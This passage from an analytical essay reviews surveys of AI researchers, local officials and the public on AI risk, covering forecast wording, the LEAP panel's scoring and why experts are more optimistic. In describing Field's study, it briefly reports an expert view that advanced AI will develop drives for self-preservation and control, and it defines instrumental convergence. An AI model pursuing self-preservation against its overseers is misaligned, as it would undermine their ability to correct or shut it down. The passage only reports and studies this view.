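Like the American public, many AI researchers who take extinction risk seriously don't rank it as their main concern. In 2024, 83% of the researchers surveyed thought that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI systems with badly chosen goals. Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern.

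### Is a priority a budget?

The question about safety research is the closest thing to a long-running series on how much effort experts want society to put into AI safety. It asks whether society should prioritise this research more or less than it does now. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that the share answering "more" rose from 49% to 69% between the first two waves. DailyAI quotes 70% for 2023, and Portfolio gives the latest figure, which is two points higher. Most of the increase therefore came before ChatGPT, and the rise since 2023 could easily be chance.

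The answers can't be converted into a budget because the question doesn't specify an amount, who should pay or what would get less money. One researcher who answers "more" may want a few extra grants, while another may want a tenth of all AI spending. Researchers might also benefit from the funding, which makes it easy for them to answer "more".

The AI Impacts question also measures relative preference, meaning whether experts want more or less safety research than there is now. As in Wlezien's thermostat model, the result could stay at 70% even if the amount of safety research they want changed. AI Impacts could improve the series by also asking what share of AI research funding should go to safety, alongside an estimate of the current share.

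Researchers who want more safety research don't necessarily want slower progress. When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one, so at least a third must want more safety research without a slowdown. The public is much less divided about speed. In September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But they answered nearly two years after the researchers and after that summer's incidents, and researchers' views might have moved in the same direction since.

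### How wording changes the forecasts

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to replace people, and researchers' answers depend heavily on how it describes that point. Some questions are about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others are about when machines could take over every occupation. The table shows the year by which researchers, taken together, thought there was a 50% chance of each.

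| Wave | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The predicted date for occupations therefore shouldn't be later than the one for tasks, but in 2024 it was 56 years later. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different versions of its questions, so differences between the groups of researchers probably don't explain the gap. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of a particular job, such as a judge or a nurse, that they can't imagine a machine doing. According to the survey report, the reason for the gap is unclear.

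A change of wording can move either date by half a century, so neither is reliable enough for a policymaker to plan around. The direction of the trend is more reliable, because both dates moved earlier in each of the two later waves.

News reports can exaggerate the trend by counting the years remaining rather than comparing forecast dates. In 2016 the even-odds date for every task was 2061, or 45 years away, and in 2022 it was 37 years away. Six years of that eight-year drop came from the passage of time, and the forecast date had moved only two years earlier. By 2024 it was 18 years away, and most of the drop since 2016 was real, because the date had moved 19 years earlier.

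### A panel that can be scored

AI Impacts uses a repeated cross-section, so it can't show which researchers changed their minds. Most of its forecasts are also about dates too far away to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) addresses both problems by questioning the same experts repeatedly, including about events in the near future. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, and compares their views with the public's. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that the project also questions experienced forecasters and measures everyone's accuracy over time.

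A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score:

score = (forecast probability – outcome)²

A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability an expert gives and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If one expert gives an event an 80% chance, another gives it 40%, and it happens, their scores are 0.04 and 0.36. The score on a single event depends mostly on luck, so researchers average scores over many questions. They can then check whether the more accurate experts also expect faster progress, which they can't do with a survey like AI Impacts'.

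Scoring helps less with the most serious risks. In late spring 2026, the institute asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of the world's population. If none happens, that won't show whether 1% or 10% was the better estimate. Experts with good records on next year's AI products may deserve more trust on this question too, but nobody knows how well their skill transfers to it.

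Even a carefully designed forecasting question can be misreported. LEAP asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after criticism. The two differ because experts can give the same answer while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. An expert who thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance and that everyone would recognise it would answer 23%. So would an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

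LEAP is also vulnerable to attrition and panel conditioning, and the institute will have to keep adding new experts because people enter and leave the field so quickly.

### Two views among experts

Experts disagree about AI risk at least as much as the public does. Field (2025) tried to find out why in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. He asked how well they knew eight technical concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

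Field found two sets of statements whose answers were correlated. People who thought that future AI systems would be tools without their own goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. He calls this the "controllable tool" view. The second set makes up the "uncontrollable agent" view, that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

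This analysis groups statements rather than people, unlike the latent class analyses of the public, so it doesn't show how many experts hold each view. The two views may be the ends of one scale. Many experts evidently don't fit either view neatly, since at least 20% must have agreed both that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% agreed) and that such risks are generally overstated (43% agreed).

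Experts who held the tool view were less familiar with safety concepts, and the least concerned experts were the least familiar. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The figure was 33% for the problem of aligning AI with human intentions. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but if his table is correct, this is wrong, because at least 37% knew a little about it.

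Field concludes that better communication about AI safety should start with its basic concepts. But people who are already worried probably read more about safety, just as enthusiasts read more about nanotechnology, so teaching sceptics these concepts might not change their minds. The sample also exaggerates the pattern, because it included only about ten safety researchers and most of them came through an AI safety fellowship. Worried people are more likely to apply to such a fellowship, and the fellows would have learned the vocabulary there. The safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with the more difficult ideas in ordinary machine learning.

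### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that asked elected officials from American counties, towns and cities the same questions in spring 2022 and again in May and June 2023. The first wave had 524 respondents and the second had 504.

| | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
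| Expect AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% | +20 |
| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% | –15 |
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% | +18 |
| Republicans who say so | 43% | 68% | +25 |
| Democrats who say so | 75% | 84% | +9 |

With a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error on the 18-point rise in support for regulation would be about 7 points, so the rise is clearly real if similar kinds of officials answered both times. If each party had about 200 officials per wave, the Republican increase would also be well outside its margin of error, but the Democratic increase could be due to chance.

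Officials became more worried over roughly the same period as the public, and the effect of ChatGPT is just as hard to separate from that of the warnings that followed. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that other influences are possible but still think it reasonable to expect further jumps in support for regulation as AI advances. Two survey waves are weak evidence for that, and public concern in Pew's surveys hardly rose between 2023 and 2026, although AI advanced a great deal.

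The surveys also help show where the parties disagree. Republican and Democratic officials expected similar effects from AI but differed more over policy, so persuading officials that AI is risky may not be enough to win their support for a particular law. Still, 72% of officials favoured rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair.

These officials have little say over frontier AI, and 57% thought it unlikely that they would make decisions about AI in the next few years. Just over half felt too poorly informed to make such decisions. Many local governments have since had to decide whether to allow data centres, so a third wave could show whether that experience has changed officials' views. Surveying state and federal legislators, whom the survey left out, would be even more useful.

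### Why are experts more optimistic than the public?

Portfolio reports that in paired surveys Pew published in 2025, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. When they asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs, the experts saw less risk and more benefit.

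Experts can be optimistic about AI in general and still fear a catastrophe. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A company quoting the Pew result and a campaign group quoting the extinction estimates could both be describing the same experts accurately.

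Some of the gap between experts and the public may come from the experts' demographics. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 were women, and college-educated men under 50 were unusually excited about AI in the Californian survey. Researchers could check this by comparing experts with members of the public of the same sex, age and education.

Experts may also be more optimistic because they know more. Brauner and colleagues cite studies in which people with more technical skill trust AI more, but also one in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk. Among Field's experts, those who knew more about safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Attitudes therefore seem to depend on what people know about as well as how much they know.

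In LEAP, the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of the forecasts, so expecting AI to advance faster doesn't explain the public's greater pessimism either. For example, the experts thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. If the experts' forecasts prove more accurate, that will be good evidence that they understand the technology better, but it won't show whether AI's effects will be good for most people.

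Self-interest is another plausible reason. AI experts' careers, and in some cases their shares, gain value as AI spreads, whereas members of the public may expect to lose their jobs to it. Field's survey offers a little evidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. The small gap between industry and academics suggests that a salary from an AI company makes little difference, but academics' careers also depend on AI. Safety researchers have the opposite interest, because their funding depends on people taking the risk seriously. People also choose jobs that fit their beliefs, so a panel would need to follow experts as they changed employers to show whether the jobs affect their beliefs.

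Finally, experts and the public may want different things. Brauner and colleagues found that the experts gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did. Suppose two people both rate a use of AI at 4 for benefit and 3 for risk. If one subtracts the whole risk and the other subtracts half of it, their overall scores are 1 and 2.5, even though they agree on the benefit and the risk. Brauner and colleagues also cite earlier research on nuclear waste and nanotechnology in which values explained part of the gap between experts and the public.

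The difference in weights is the best evidence that values matter, although it doesn't rule out self-interest, since people who expect to gain from a technology may find its risks easier to accept. The explanation matters for policy because better information could narrow the gap if the public is mistaken about what AI can do, and legislators would then have a reason to rely more on experts. But if the public accepts less risk for the same benefit, information won't change that, and expertise in machine learning doesn't give anyone a stronger claim to decide how much risk a country should take.
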